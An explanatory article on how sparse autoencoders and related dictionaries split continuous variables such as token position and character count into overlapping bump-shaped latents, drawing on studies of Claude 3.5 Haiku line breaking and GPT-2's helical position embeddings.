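# How sparse dictionaries split token position and character count into overlapping latents in transformers

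## Token position, character count and sparse dictionaries

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, read text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and predict the next one. The right prediction sometimes depends on the position in the text. For example, in a document with limited line length, a newline should follow when the next word would no longer fit, so the model needs some estimate of how many characters the line already holds. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, look for such quantities in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction, and their findings depend on the tool they use.

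In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines. They averaged the activations of all tokens with the same character count, meaning tokens that end the same number of characters into their line. The averages for successive counts fell along a smooth curve, with one point for each count. They also decomposed the activations with a sparse dictionary, a second network with a very large number of units, nearly all of them at zero for any given token. A token that ends 42 characters into its line activates two of these units, or latents: one responds to counts from about 35 to 55, the other to counts from about 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, so the second latent can be active at 42 even though 42 lies just outside its range. At some other counts, three neighbouring latents are active.

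Both descriptions come from the same activations. Relating them requires some knowledge of what a transformer computes and how each method works.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which interpretability researchers still use because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. Its tokenizer treats a space as part of the word that follows, so "Hello" becomes 15496 at the start of a text and 18435 after a space. Neither integer encodes the number of characters in the token.

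The model then looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. A series of layers modifies this vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

$$x_{mid} = x + \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}_h(x;\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

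The first sum runs over the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for that token and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and computes a weighted sum of information from the tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

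Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. The same 768 numbers encode the word's meaning, its place in the text and the length of the line, so finding any one of these requires separating it from the others.

### Counting in tokens and counting in characters

Token position is the index of a token in the context, the stretch of text that the model has in front of it. Character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. The following text has a line width of 30, meaning that no line may exceed 30 characters:

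```
The ferry leaves the harbour
at noon and returns before
dark, unless the wind turns
north.
```

Suppose that each word forms one token together with the space before it, and that the comma and each newline are tokens of their own. Counting positions from 0 gives these values for some of the tokens:

| Token | Line | Token position | Character count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| " leaves" | 1 | 2 | 16 |
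| " harbour" | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| "at" | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| " before" | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| " the" | 3 | 15 | 16 |
| " turns" | 3 | 17 | 27 |

Token position rises by one with every token, while character count rises by the length of each token and resets after each newline. " leaves" and the second " the" therefore share a count of 16, although they are thirteen positions apart. A model also has to infer a third quantity, line width. After the first line of the example, the width must be at least 28, because "harbour" fitted, and at most 30, because adding a space and "at" would have brought the line to 31.

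Transformers also get the two counts in different ways. Character count is not in the input, so a model must learn the length of each token and add up the lengths since the last newline. Designers build token position into the architecture, and have done so in more than one way.

### Learned position vectors and rotary encoding

Attention scores compare the contents of tokens. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that in the basic form of attention, where every token can attend to every other, shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way. Designers therefore have to supply information about order separately.

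GPT-2 uses a table of learned position vectors. The model has one vector $p_i$ for each of 1,024 positions, and each vector has 768 numbers, as many as a token embedding. The residual stream begins as the plain sum of the two:

$$x_i = e(\text{token}_i) + p_i$$

Training sets the numbers in the table along with the rest of the model's weights. Li points out that nothing in the scheme ties the vectors of adjacent positions to one another. Position 500 could in principle have a vector quite unlike that of position 501. The post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* showed that the trained model's vectors nevertheless trace a smooth curve. This regularity comes from training.

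Most later models use rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. It adds nothing to the embeddings. Each attention head splits its query and key vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query stands at position $m$ and the key at position $n$, and if a pair turns by an angle $\theta$ per token, the pair's contribution to the score is

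$$(R(m\theta)\,q)^\top (R(n\theta)\,k) = q^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k$$

where $R$ is the rotation matrix. The two absolute positions have dropped out and only the distance $n-m$ remains. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. With the usual settings the fastest completes a turn in about six tokens, while the slowest typically do not complete one within the length of text on which the model trains, as Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, note. They call rotary encoding the standard choice for modern language models, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) lists the LLaMA, PaLM, CodeGen and DeepSeek families among its users. Some developers do not disclose their scheme, and Li cautions against guessing it.

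How a model encodes position affects what a sparse dictionary can find. GPT-2 adds a known vector for each token's absolute position to the residual stream before the first layer. A rotary model's input contains no such vector, and the rotation usually doesn't change the values, which are the content that attention heads copy. If latents deeper in a rotary model respond to absolute token position, earlier layers must have produced that signal. Under both schemes, earlier layers must also produce any signal for character count.

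### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on the activations of a language model while the language model itself stays frozen. Its task is to reproduce each activation vector from a small number of ingredients. Let $x$ be an activation vector, for instance the residual stream of one token after one layer. The autoencoder computes

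$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b'$$

The vector $z$ holds the activations of the latents, and it has many more entries than $x$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positively active. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ and the offsets $b$ and $b'$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

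The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Each latent has two vectors of its own. Its encoder, a row of $W_{enc}$ with an entry of $b$, determines how strongly the latent activates on a given input. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, is what the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation. Writing $d_i$ for the decoder vector of latent $i$ gives

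$$\hat{x} = b' + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

in which only the active latents contribute. (Many papers, Anthropic's among them, use the word "feature" for a latent.)

The autoencoder could lower the penalty as written, without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. To prevent this, designers either hold the decoder vectors at length one, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) does in its definition, or multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Another common variant drops the penalty and allows at most $k$ latents to be active at once.

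Sparse dictionaries rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. This works reasonably well as long as few features are present at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, argued that sparse autoencoders could disentangle these directions from unlabelled activations, and that the results were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. Bhalla and colleagues observe that much of this work implicitly assumes one independent direction per concept. That assumption suits a concept that is either present or absent, such as a reference to a particular city, but character count takes a range of values, and neighbouring values resemble each other.

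A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty, but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP and has to predict that MLP's output, so its error term is

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2$$

with $\hat{y}$ for the transcoder's output. The decoder vectors of a transcoder therefore describe what an MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas those of an autoencoder describe what the stream already contains. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. They examined 50 random latents from each dictionary without knowing which dictionary a latent came from, and judged 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's to be interpretable. With samples of that size the gap means little, and the fair reading is that the two are about equally legible.

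A crosscoder works on several layers at once. In the basic version that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, the encoder sums contributions from the activations $a^l$ of all the layers $l$ it covers, and each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer that it helps to reconstruct:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{enc}^l\, a^l + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W_{dec}^l\, z + b'^l$$

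A crosscoder spans multiple layers because information often stays in the residual stream for many of them. Separate autoencoders would need a new latent for that information at each layer, but a crosscoder can use one latent throughout. The latent's decoder vectors may point in different directions at different layers, and Lindsey and colleagues found that they often drift substantially. The Claude study uses a "weakly causal" crosscoder with 10 million latents, in which each latent reads from a single layer and reconstructs that layer and the later ones.

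"Sparse dictionary" covers all three designs. None of them is part of the language model, and their latents are not its neurons.

### Averaged activations, manifolds and place cells

The curve in the Claude study comes from a procedure that involves no dictionary. The researcher chooses a variable, such as character count, runs the model on text in which its value is known for every token, and sorts the activation vectors by that value. Averaging within each group gives one mean vector per value:

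$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{t:\ \text{count}(t) = c} x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $N_c$ is the number of tokens with count $c$. Averaging largely removes whatever varies independently of the count, including most of the meaning of individual words, but it keeps anything that regularly occurs with a particular count, such as the kinds of words that tend to open a line.

Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the means vary most, next the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The 150 means for counts from 1 to 150 could span up to 149 dimensions. If the first few directions hold nearly all of the variance, the means lie close to a space of few dimensions, and plotting them there shows their arrangement. Bhalla and colleagues applied principal component analysis to activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from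 Meta, for ages, temperatures, days of the week and colours, and found smooth curved shapes in each case.

Interpretability researchers call such a shape a manifold, a word with a strict definition in mathematics. Bhalla and colleagues admit that its use for neural networks is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Empirically, they use it to mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which the activations appear to lie. For token position and character count, the structure is a curve that bends through several dimensions, and a single number gives a point's location along it.

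Researchers can sort latent activations by character count too. A latent's tuning curve plots its mean activation against the count, and its receptive field is the range of counts over which it is active. Both terms come from neuroscience. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, which are neurons, known mainly from studies of rodents, that fire when the animal is in a particular region of its surroundings. The regions overlap, so an observer can estimate the animal's location from which cells are firing and how strongly, even though each cell covers only a small part of the space.

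## How overlapping latents reproduce a curve

On a curve, the encoder alone is enough to give a latent a limited receptive field. At the point $\mu_c$, for instance the mean activation vector at character count $c$, latent $i$ has the activation

$$z_i(c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot \mu_c + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's row of $W_{enc}$. The points at which the dot product and the offset cancel form a flat boundary through the activation space. The latent is off on one side of the boundary. On the other side, its activation grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The receptive field is the stretch of the curve that lies on the active side.

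### Ramps, bumps and periodic latents

A straight line crosses a flat boundary at most once. If a model stored token position along a straight line, the tuning curve of a latent that responded to position would be a ramp, with activation changing steadily from some position onwards or up to some position. A bump rises from zero to a peak and returns to zero, so the curve that stores position must cross the boundary, turn and come back. Latents with bumps are therefore indirect evidence that this curve bends.

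A curve that winds, such as a helix, can cross the same boundary many times and produce a periodic latent. Bhalla and colleagues found examples in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that state a year. The activations for successive years follow a helix. Some latents are active every ten years, following the last digit, while others carry information about the decade. A periodic latent narrows down the year only in combination with others.

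Whether a latent looks periodic can also depend on how much of the curve the data cover. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024), an informal research note, examines a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's input vectors. Before the ReLU, the values of its position latents roughly follow sine waves. Within the 128 positions covered in training, each wave rises above zero only once, so each latent has a single bump after the ReLU.

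One ramp could in principle represent a whole variable, because its height gives the value. Neuroscientists call this variable coding, and they call the use of many units, each tuned to a limited range, value coding. Olah and Batson draw this comparison in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), noting that a vision model could represent a curve's orientation with two neurons, one for the sine and one for the cosine of the angle, but that researchers instead found about ten, each responding to its own range of orientations. In a toy problem with features arranged around a circle, they also observed "emergent discretization", in which a network represents a continuous variable through discrete units. They describe these results as extremely preliminary and suspect that the finest divisions may come from a failure of training.

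When latents have bump-shaped responses, it takes several of them to determine the value. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, where latents with overlapping receptive fields jointly encode a location on the curve.

### Ten latents on a circle

The simplest curve that bends is a circle of radius 1. Suppose that ten decoder vectors of length 1 point from its centre to the angles 0°, 36°, 72° and so on. Each latent's encoder points in the same direction as its decoder vector, so its dot product with a point on the circle depends only on the cosine of the angle $\varphi_i$ between them. The slope and the offset of the encoder are still free. Two requirements determine them:

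- At a peak, where one latent is active, the reconstruction should have length 1, so the activation must be 1.
- Halfway between two peaks, where two neighbours are equally active, the length should again be 1. Each activation must then be $1/(2\cos 18°) \approx 0.526$.

The result is

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(9.69\cos\varphi_i - 8.69)$$

which reaches zero about 26.3° from the peak. Each receptive field is thus about 52.5° wide. Since the peaks are 36° apart, an average of 52.5/36 ≈ 1.46 latents are active. Two are active on 46% of the circle, and only one on the remaining 54%.

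The table covers points from the peak of the latent at 0° to the midpoint between that latent and its neighbour at 36°. The error is the distance between the true point and its reconstruction.

| True angle | Latent at 0° | Latent at 36° | Reconstructed angle | Reconstructed length | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5° | 0.96 | 0 | 0° | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 9.7° | 0.86 | 0 | 0° | 0.86 | 0.21 |
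| 12° | 0.79 | 0.16 | 5.9° | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 15° | 0.67 | 0.36 | 12.3° | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 18° | 0.53 | 0.53 | 18.0° | 1.00 | 0 |

From about 10°, the mechanism works as intended. One activation falls as the other rises, so the weighted sum of the two decoder vectors rotates from one vector's direction towards the other's. Beyond 18°, the same values recur in reverse order, with the two latents swapped.

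Close to a peak, however, only one latent is active, and the reconstruction can only move along that latent's decoder vector. As the true point moves from 0° to 9.7°, the reconstruction moves inwards to a length of 0.86 without turning. Then the neighbouring latent switches on and the reconstruction abruptly changes direction. The same happens on the other side of the peak, so the reconstructed curve has corners near each decoder vector and is smooth in between. A single activation also doesn't determine which side of the peak the point is on, since a value of 0.96 fits both 5° and −5°.

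Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they reconstructed activations from the character-count latents alone and averaged the reconstructions for each count. The resulting curve closely followed the curve of the true averages but had "mild kinks" near the decoder vectors, which reminded them of a spline, a curve made by joining simple pieces. The changing set of active latents is a likely cause here too. The kinks are probably milder than on the circle because two latents are active at most counts. Averaging should also smooth the kinks, because a latent may be active for one token and inactive for another with the same count. Bhalla and colleagues likewise describe their reconstructions in Llama as piecewise linear, with each latent contributing a local patch.

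Wider bumps would close the gaps on the circle but make the reconstruction less accurate elsewhere. If every bump still peaked at 1 but extended to the neighbour's peak, 36° away, two latents would be active everywhere except at the peaks, and the reconstruction would be 41% too long halfway between peaks. To reconstruct the circle exactly from two neighbours, a latent's activation would have to be $\sin(36° - \varphi)/\sin 36°$ at distance $\varphi$ from its peak. This function has a sharp point at its peak, unlike a cosine, which is flat there. At 9.7°, the exact values for the two neighbours are 0.75 and 0.29, while the narrower thresholded cosines give 0.86 and 0.

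### Why training accepts many latents

Four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly. Their decoder vectors point in the positive and negative directions of the two axes, and their activations are $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm\cos\theta)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm\sin\theta)$, with no offset. Training can still produce more than four latents because of the sparsity penalty.

Suppose that two neighbours reconstruct every point exactly and that their decoder vectors are an angle $s$ apart. At an angle $\varphi$ from one of them, the two activations add up to

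$$\frac{\sin(s-\varphi) + \sin\varphi}{\sin s} = \frac{\cos(s/2 - \varphi)}{\cos(s/2)}$$

The penalty multiplies this sum of activations by $\lambda$. The sum is 1 at a peak and rises to its maximum, $1/\cos(s/2)$, halfway between peaks. This maximum is 2 for three latents spaced 120° apart and 1.05 for ten latents spaced 36° apart. Two vectors 120° apart partly cancel each other, so their activations must be large to produce a vector of length 1, whereas vectors 36° apart point in nearly the same direction and cancel very little.

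Averaged over the circle, the sum of the weights falls from 1.65 with three latents to 1.27 with four, 1.03 with ten and 1.006 with twenty-four. It cannot fall below 1 if the reconstruction is exact, because a weighted sum of unit vectors is never longer than the sum of the weights. Each additional latent lowers the sum, but the reductions soon become tiny.

Finer tiling can also reduce the reconstruction error when a curve runs through more than two dimensions. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a study of how autoencoder error changes with dictionary size, gives a geometric explanation. The weighted sum of $k$ active latents lies in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions. The gap between a curved structure and its best flat approximation is proportional to the curvature times the squared distance from the point of contact, so halving the distance that each set of active latents has to cover should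 reduce the gap to roughly a quarter. An autoencoder could avoid this error by using one fixed group of latents for the whole curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, but it might need as many active latents as there are dimensions in the space the curve spans.

Even so, autoencoders do not learn one latent for every token position. Chughtai and Lau note that the vectors of adjacent positions in GPT-2 are very similar, and suggest that the sparsity penalty discourages highly similar latents. The sums above point to a somewhat different explanation. On the circle, similar latents slightly lower the penalty. But once the tiling is fairly fine, adding another latent to the same curve reduces the loss so little that the latent is more useful elsewhere in the dictionary.

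### The risk of ever finer tiling

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied how a dictionary divides its latents between one curve and everything else. They trained ReLU sparse autoencoders, with the usual sparsity penalty, on points from a circle of radius 1, and showed the solutions with 4, 8 and 24 latents. As the number of latents grew, each one covered a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The circle could take dozens of latents before the loss levelled off.

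Using many latents to reproduce one curve could be a problem because a dictionary has a limited number of them. A curve that appears in much of the text, as position does, contributes to the loss on many tokens. Reproducing it slightly better may therefore reduce the total loss more than adding a latent for a rare feature the dictionary has not yet found. The dictionary could then grow without finding many new features, and researchers would see finer and finer pieces of what they already knew.

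To find out when this happens, they assumed that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that rare features are very rare, and a small $\beta$ means that the loss on a curve keeps falling slowly as latents accumulate. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

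$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and the share of latents that find something new shrinks towards zero. A single curve can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with one very common curve and otherwise only features that are either present or absent, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features when $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$.

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for real models are unknown. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which are higher-dimensional relatives of the circle. One estimate of $\alpha$, which they call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and gives 0.07 to 0.34. Taken at face value, these numbers would put dictionaries in the bad regime.

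Their best argument against it comes from an experiment that varied the length of the vectors. Points on a hollow sphere are all equally far from the centre, but when that distance ranged from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. For a circle, this is the four-latent solution.

The ten-latent circle tiles poorly when the input's length varies, because its narrow bumps depend on a steep slope of 9.69 and a large negative offset of −8.69. If a point at one of the peaks moves inwards to 90% of its length, the activation of the latent there drops from 1 to 0.03, and the point nearly vanishes from the reconstruction. The four-latent solution has no offsets, so its activations shrink in proportion to the input and the reconstruction stays exact. Steep slopes also amplify noise. An error of 0.01 along the encoder direction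 changes an activation by about 0.1 with ten latents, and by nearly 0.6 with twenty-four latents constructed in the same way, where the slope is about 58.

Character count may be closer to the hollow circle than most variables are. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve lets the model represent different counts with vectors of similar length, whereas a straight line would need very long vectors for large counts. Tiling should suit such a curve, but noise in the activations would still limit how fine the tiling can become. The researchers did find the same kind of character-count latents in Claude dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting by line width.

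Michaud and colleagues also looked for very fine tiling in existing dictionaries. If many latents tiled one curve, neighbouring latents would have almost parallel decoder vectors, so the cosine of the angle between them (their cosine similarity) would be close to 1. In sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, they found no large group of such latents. Some of the autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined more closely, the neighbour never activated across more than 250 million tokens. In an autoencoder for the vision model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents did have nearly parallel neighbours, although these could be duplicates, which the penalty does little to prevent.

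The Gemma result makes extremely fine tiling unlikely in those dictionaries but has little bearing on coarser tiling. A similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14°, while neighbours on the ten-latent circle have a similarity of 0.81, or about 36°.

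## Token position at the input of GPT-2

At the input of GPT-2, researchers can read the curve for token position directly from the table of position vectors $p_t$, whereas deeper in a network they have to estimate it by averaging activations. The input is therefore a good place to check what a sparse autoencoder does with a curve.

### The helix in the position table

In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, a post from July 2023, Adam Yedidia applied principal component analysis to the position vectors of several GPT-2 models. In the smallest model, three of the 768 directions account for 90% of the variance. Plotted along those three directions, the vectors form a helix, a curve that circles an axis while advancing along it.

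Others had seen parts of the pattern earlier. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, credit Adam Scherlis (2022) along with Yedidia. Yedidia mentions a forum post whose author noticed that many individual entries of the vectors look like sine waves when plotted against position. He also credits Lukas Finnveden with finding that the similarity between two position vectors rises and falls periodically with the distance between them.

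A helix accounts for both observations. An idealised version is

$$p_t \approx m + r\cos(\omega t)\,u + r\sin(\omega t)\,v + c\,t\,a$$

where $m$ is a fixed vector and $u$, $v$ and $a$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The curve has radius $r$, turns by an angle $\omega$ per token and advances by $c$ per token along the axis $a$. Each of the 768 entries is a weighted sum of these terms, so it follows a sine wave plus a steady drift. The squared distance between two positions is

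$$\lVert p_t - p_s \rVert^2 = 2r^2\big(1-\cos \omega(t-s)\big) + c^2(t-s)^2$$

Neighbouring positions have nearly the same vector. The first term is largest when two positions are half a turn apart. It returns to zero when they are a full turn apart, so only the advance along the axis separates their vectors. As the distance between positions grows, their similarity therefore falls and then partly recovers.

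The real table departs from the formula, mostly at its ends. Yedidia found that positions 0 and 1023 are outliers and that the start of the helix frays in OpenAI's models. When he left out the first 100 positions, the fraying disappeared and three directions explained substantially more of the variance. A separate analysis of those 100 positions showed that their vectors are further apart than later ones. Gibson (2025) found a similar boundary in the vectors' lengths, which vary only moderately after about position 100.

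Yedidia compared nine models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all of them except GPT-2 XL. The Stanford helices have more turns and are less regular. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports the same shape in a much smaller network, which also has an outlier at position 1023. One guess in that post is that the last vector matters less than the others because no later token attends to it.

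The helix also survives the first few layers. Ning and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from old books, averaged the residual stream over passages and over the middle layers, and plotted six principal components in pairs. Position traced a clear pattern in all 15 plots. (They name GPT-2 Large as their model, although the twelve blocks they list match GPT-2 small.)

A learned position table does not have to look like this, however. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, measured the cosine similarity between position vectors in several models that learn such a table:

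| Model | Training text | Similarity as two positions move apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Web text | Strong periodic oscillation |
| OPT 350M | General text | Periodic, like GPT-2 |
| OPT 125M and 1.3B to 6.7B | General text | No such periodic structure |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | Academic papers | Periodic |
| Galactica 6.7B | Academic papers | Closer to a simple decrease |
| CodeParrot 110M | Python code | Periodic, but unlike GPT-2 of similar size |
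| GPT-2 124M, retrained | Neuroscience articles | Weak decrease up to 450 tokens, below zero, then back to zero |

Similarity that falls below zero and rises again is called ringing. The retrained model in the last row has the same architecture as GPT-2 small but lacks its strong oscillation, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the helix. Luo and Love suspect that the training data shape the pattern, but they leave open whether the oscillations are useful or an artefact of training.

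Why GPT-2 learned a helix is also unsettled. A commenter on Yedidia's post proposed that the helix helps attention heads look back a fixed number of tokens. A head that attends to the token $N$ places back needs the query at position $t$ to match the key at position $t-N$, for every $t$. On a helix, moving back $N$ places is the same rotation and shift from any position, so a single set of weights could do it for all positions.

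Another reader objected that a straight line would also work, because moving back $N$ places along it is always the same shift. But a line would need very long vectors for late positions, as it would for large character counts. GPT-2 also rescales its activations to a standard size before every attention layer and MLP (layer normalisation), which would erase much of the difference between two distant points on the same line. Gibson likewise suggests that vectors of stable length help the model handle layer normalisation. These arguments are plausible, but they would apply equally to the models without a helix, and nobody in the discussion tested them.

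### Fifty latents for 128 positions

Joseph Bloom trained the sparse autoencoder that Chughtai and Lau examined. It is one of a set he released for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream with the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists the autoencoder's settings as 24,576 latents with a ReLU and 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

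Chughtai and Lau passed every possible input through the autoencoder and recorded the activation of every latent. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and the dictionary's training covered 128 positions, so there are 50,257 × 128 ≈ 6.4 million possible inputs, each the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. For most dictionaries, researchers can only sample the activations that the language model might produce.

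To find latents that respond to position, they gave each latent $i$ a positional score,

$$s_i = \max_{pos}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{tok}\ f_i(tok, pos)$$

where $f_i(tok, pos)$ is the activation of the latent for a given token at a given position. The inner mean is the latent's tuning curve for token position, and the score is the height of that curve at its peak.

Suppose a latent has an activation of 20 on ten tokens and 0 on all others. Its mean over the vocabulary is 200/50,257 ≈ 0.004 at every position, so its score is tiny. A latent with an activation of only 2, but on every token at position 40, scores 2. However, a latent that was active for every token beginning with a space would also score highly, although it has nothing to do with position. The score therefore only identifies candidates, and their tuning curves are needed to tell whether they depend on position.

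The scores drop quickly, and Chughtai and Lau count only about 50 positional latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary. Their activations vary little from token to token at a given position, so they respond to position itself. Each latent's activation has a single bump, and together the bumps cover all 128 positions.

As described in the previous section, these bumps are the parts of sine waves that rise above zero. The waves come from the helix, because the dot product of any fixed vector with a helix is a sine wave plus a drift.

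On average there is one positional latent for every two or three positions. Each of the first few positions has one or more latents of its own, and these have the strongest activations, while later positions share latents that cover wider ranges. Chughtai and Lau expected this because the early position vectors lie further apart, so the curve they trace is longer there and takes more latents with limited receptive fields to cover. The size of a receptive field thus corresponds more closely to distance along the curve than to the number of tokens.

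They also compared the latents' learned directions with the position table, matching each latent to the position where its bump peaks. For an accurate reconstruction, the contributions of the latents active at position 40, plus the decoder's constant offset, must sum to roughly $p_{40}$. If one latent contributes most of that sum near its peak, its decoder vector should point in roughly the same direction as the position vector.

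### Position latents and token latents

Chughtai and Lau also tested whether the dictionary separates position from token identity. Their hypothesis was that the activation of every latent has the form

$$f_i(x_{tok} + x_{pos}) = g_i(x_{tok}) + h_i(x_{pos})$$

where one of the two functions is zero for each latent. A latent would then respond either to the token or to the position, never to both.

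Before the ReLU, every latent already adds up the two influences, because its encoder is linear:

$$w_i \cdot (x_{tok} + x_{pos}) + b_i = w_i \cdot x_{tok} + w_i \cdot x_{pos} + b_i$$

The main claim of the hypothesis is that one of the two dot products barely varies. For a positional latent, $w_i \cdot x_{tok}$ must be nearly the same for all tokens. If both terms varied, the ReLU would make the latent's response to a token depend on the token's position.

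Position is fairly easy to separate from token identity in GPT-2. In a comment under his post, Yedidia reported that the token embeddings lie mostly outside the three directions that hold most of the variation in position. An encoder that reads mainly along those three directions therefore picks up little about the token.

The experiment largely confirmed the hypothesis. For a fixed token, some latents have the same activation at every position. A second group has lower activations and switches on and off as the position changes. Chughtai and Lau first called the two groups "entirely disjoint" and later changed this to "(almost) entirely disjoint".

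There are only 24,576 latents for 50,257 tokens, so each token cannot have its own latent, and related tokens share them. For example, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) describes a latent at layer 0 of GPT-2 small whose top tokens include "climb", "climbed", "climbs" and "climber", and another for "triangles", "Triangle" and "triangular". Of the 364 latents in GPT-2 small that the study classifies as single-token, 331 are at layer 0. This fits the additive structure of the input, where token identity has been combined only with position.

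### Beyond position 128

GPT-2 accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens, but this dictionary was trained on only the first 128 positions. When Chughtai and Lau tested it on later positions, the reconstruction broke down in two ways.

Positional latents whose bumps lie within the first 128 positions switched on again much later in the text, as though the token stood near the beginning. The activations of token latents were stable up to the end of the training range, but beyond it they became noisy, and latents that should have stayed off began to fire. One latent that normally responds to arrows such as "->" fired on the word fragment "leep" late in a text.

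Chughtai and Lau note that when a dictionary fails at positions beyond its training length, its reconstruction error can be significantly worse than that of a random vector with a similar norm. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation, so its expected squared error is about twice the activation's squared norm, which is twice the error from returning zero.

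The circle with ten latents from the previous section shows how the positional part can fail. Suppose position goes round the circle once every 400 tokens and training covers only positions 0 to 127. Training would then produce only the latents that peak at positions 0, 40, 80 and 120.

| Position | Angle on the circle | Active latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18° | Peaks at 0 and 40, both 0.53 | Correct |
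| 100 | 90° | Peaks at 80 and 120, both 0.53 | Correct |
| 250 | 225° | None | Position missing |
| 420 | 378°, the same as 18° | Peaks at 0 and 40, both 0.53 | Read as position 20 |

From about position 150 to 370 the latents contribute nothing, and then their activations repeat from the beginning. GPT-2's real helix is more complicated because it also moves along its axis, away from the early positions. This drift adds a growing amount to each latent's input, which the offset $b_i$ was never adjusted to cancel. The period of 400 is invented, but a winding curve will eventually bring any latent that responds to one part of a turn close to its threshold again.

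The encoder equation also explains the spurious token latents. In the training range, $w_i \cdot x_{pos}$ is almost constant for the arrow latent, and the offset $b_i$ compensates for it. Training included no later positions, so nothing kept $w_i$ insensitive to their vectors. If the dot product at a later position rises by more than the margin that normally keeps "leep" below the threshold, the latent activates on "leep".

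Chughtai and Lau give essentially the same explanation in terms of superposition. The encoder can learn to suppress interference only between features that occur in training. Vectors from beyond position 128 cause errors both because the dictionary has no latents to reproduce them and because they interfere with the latents it has.

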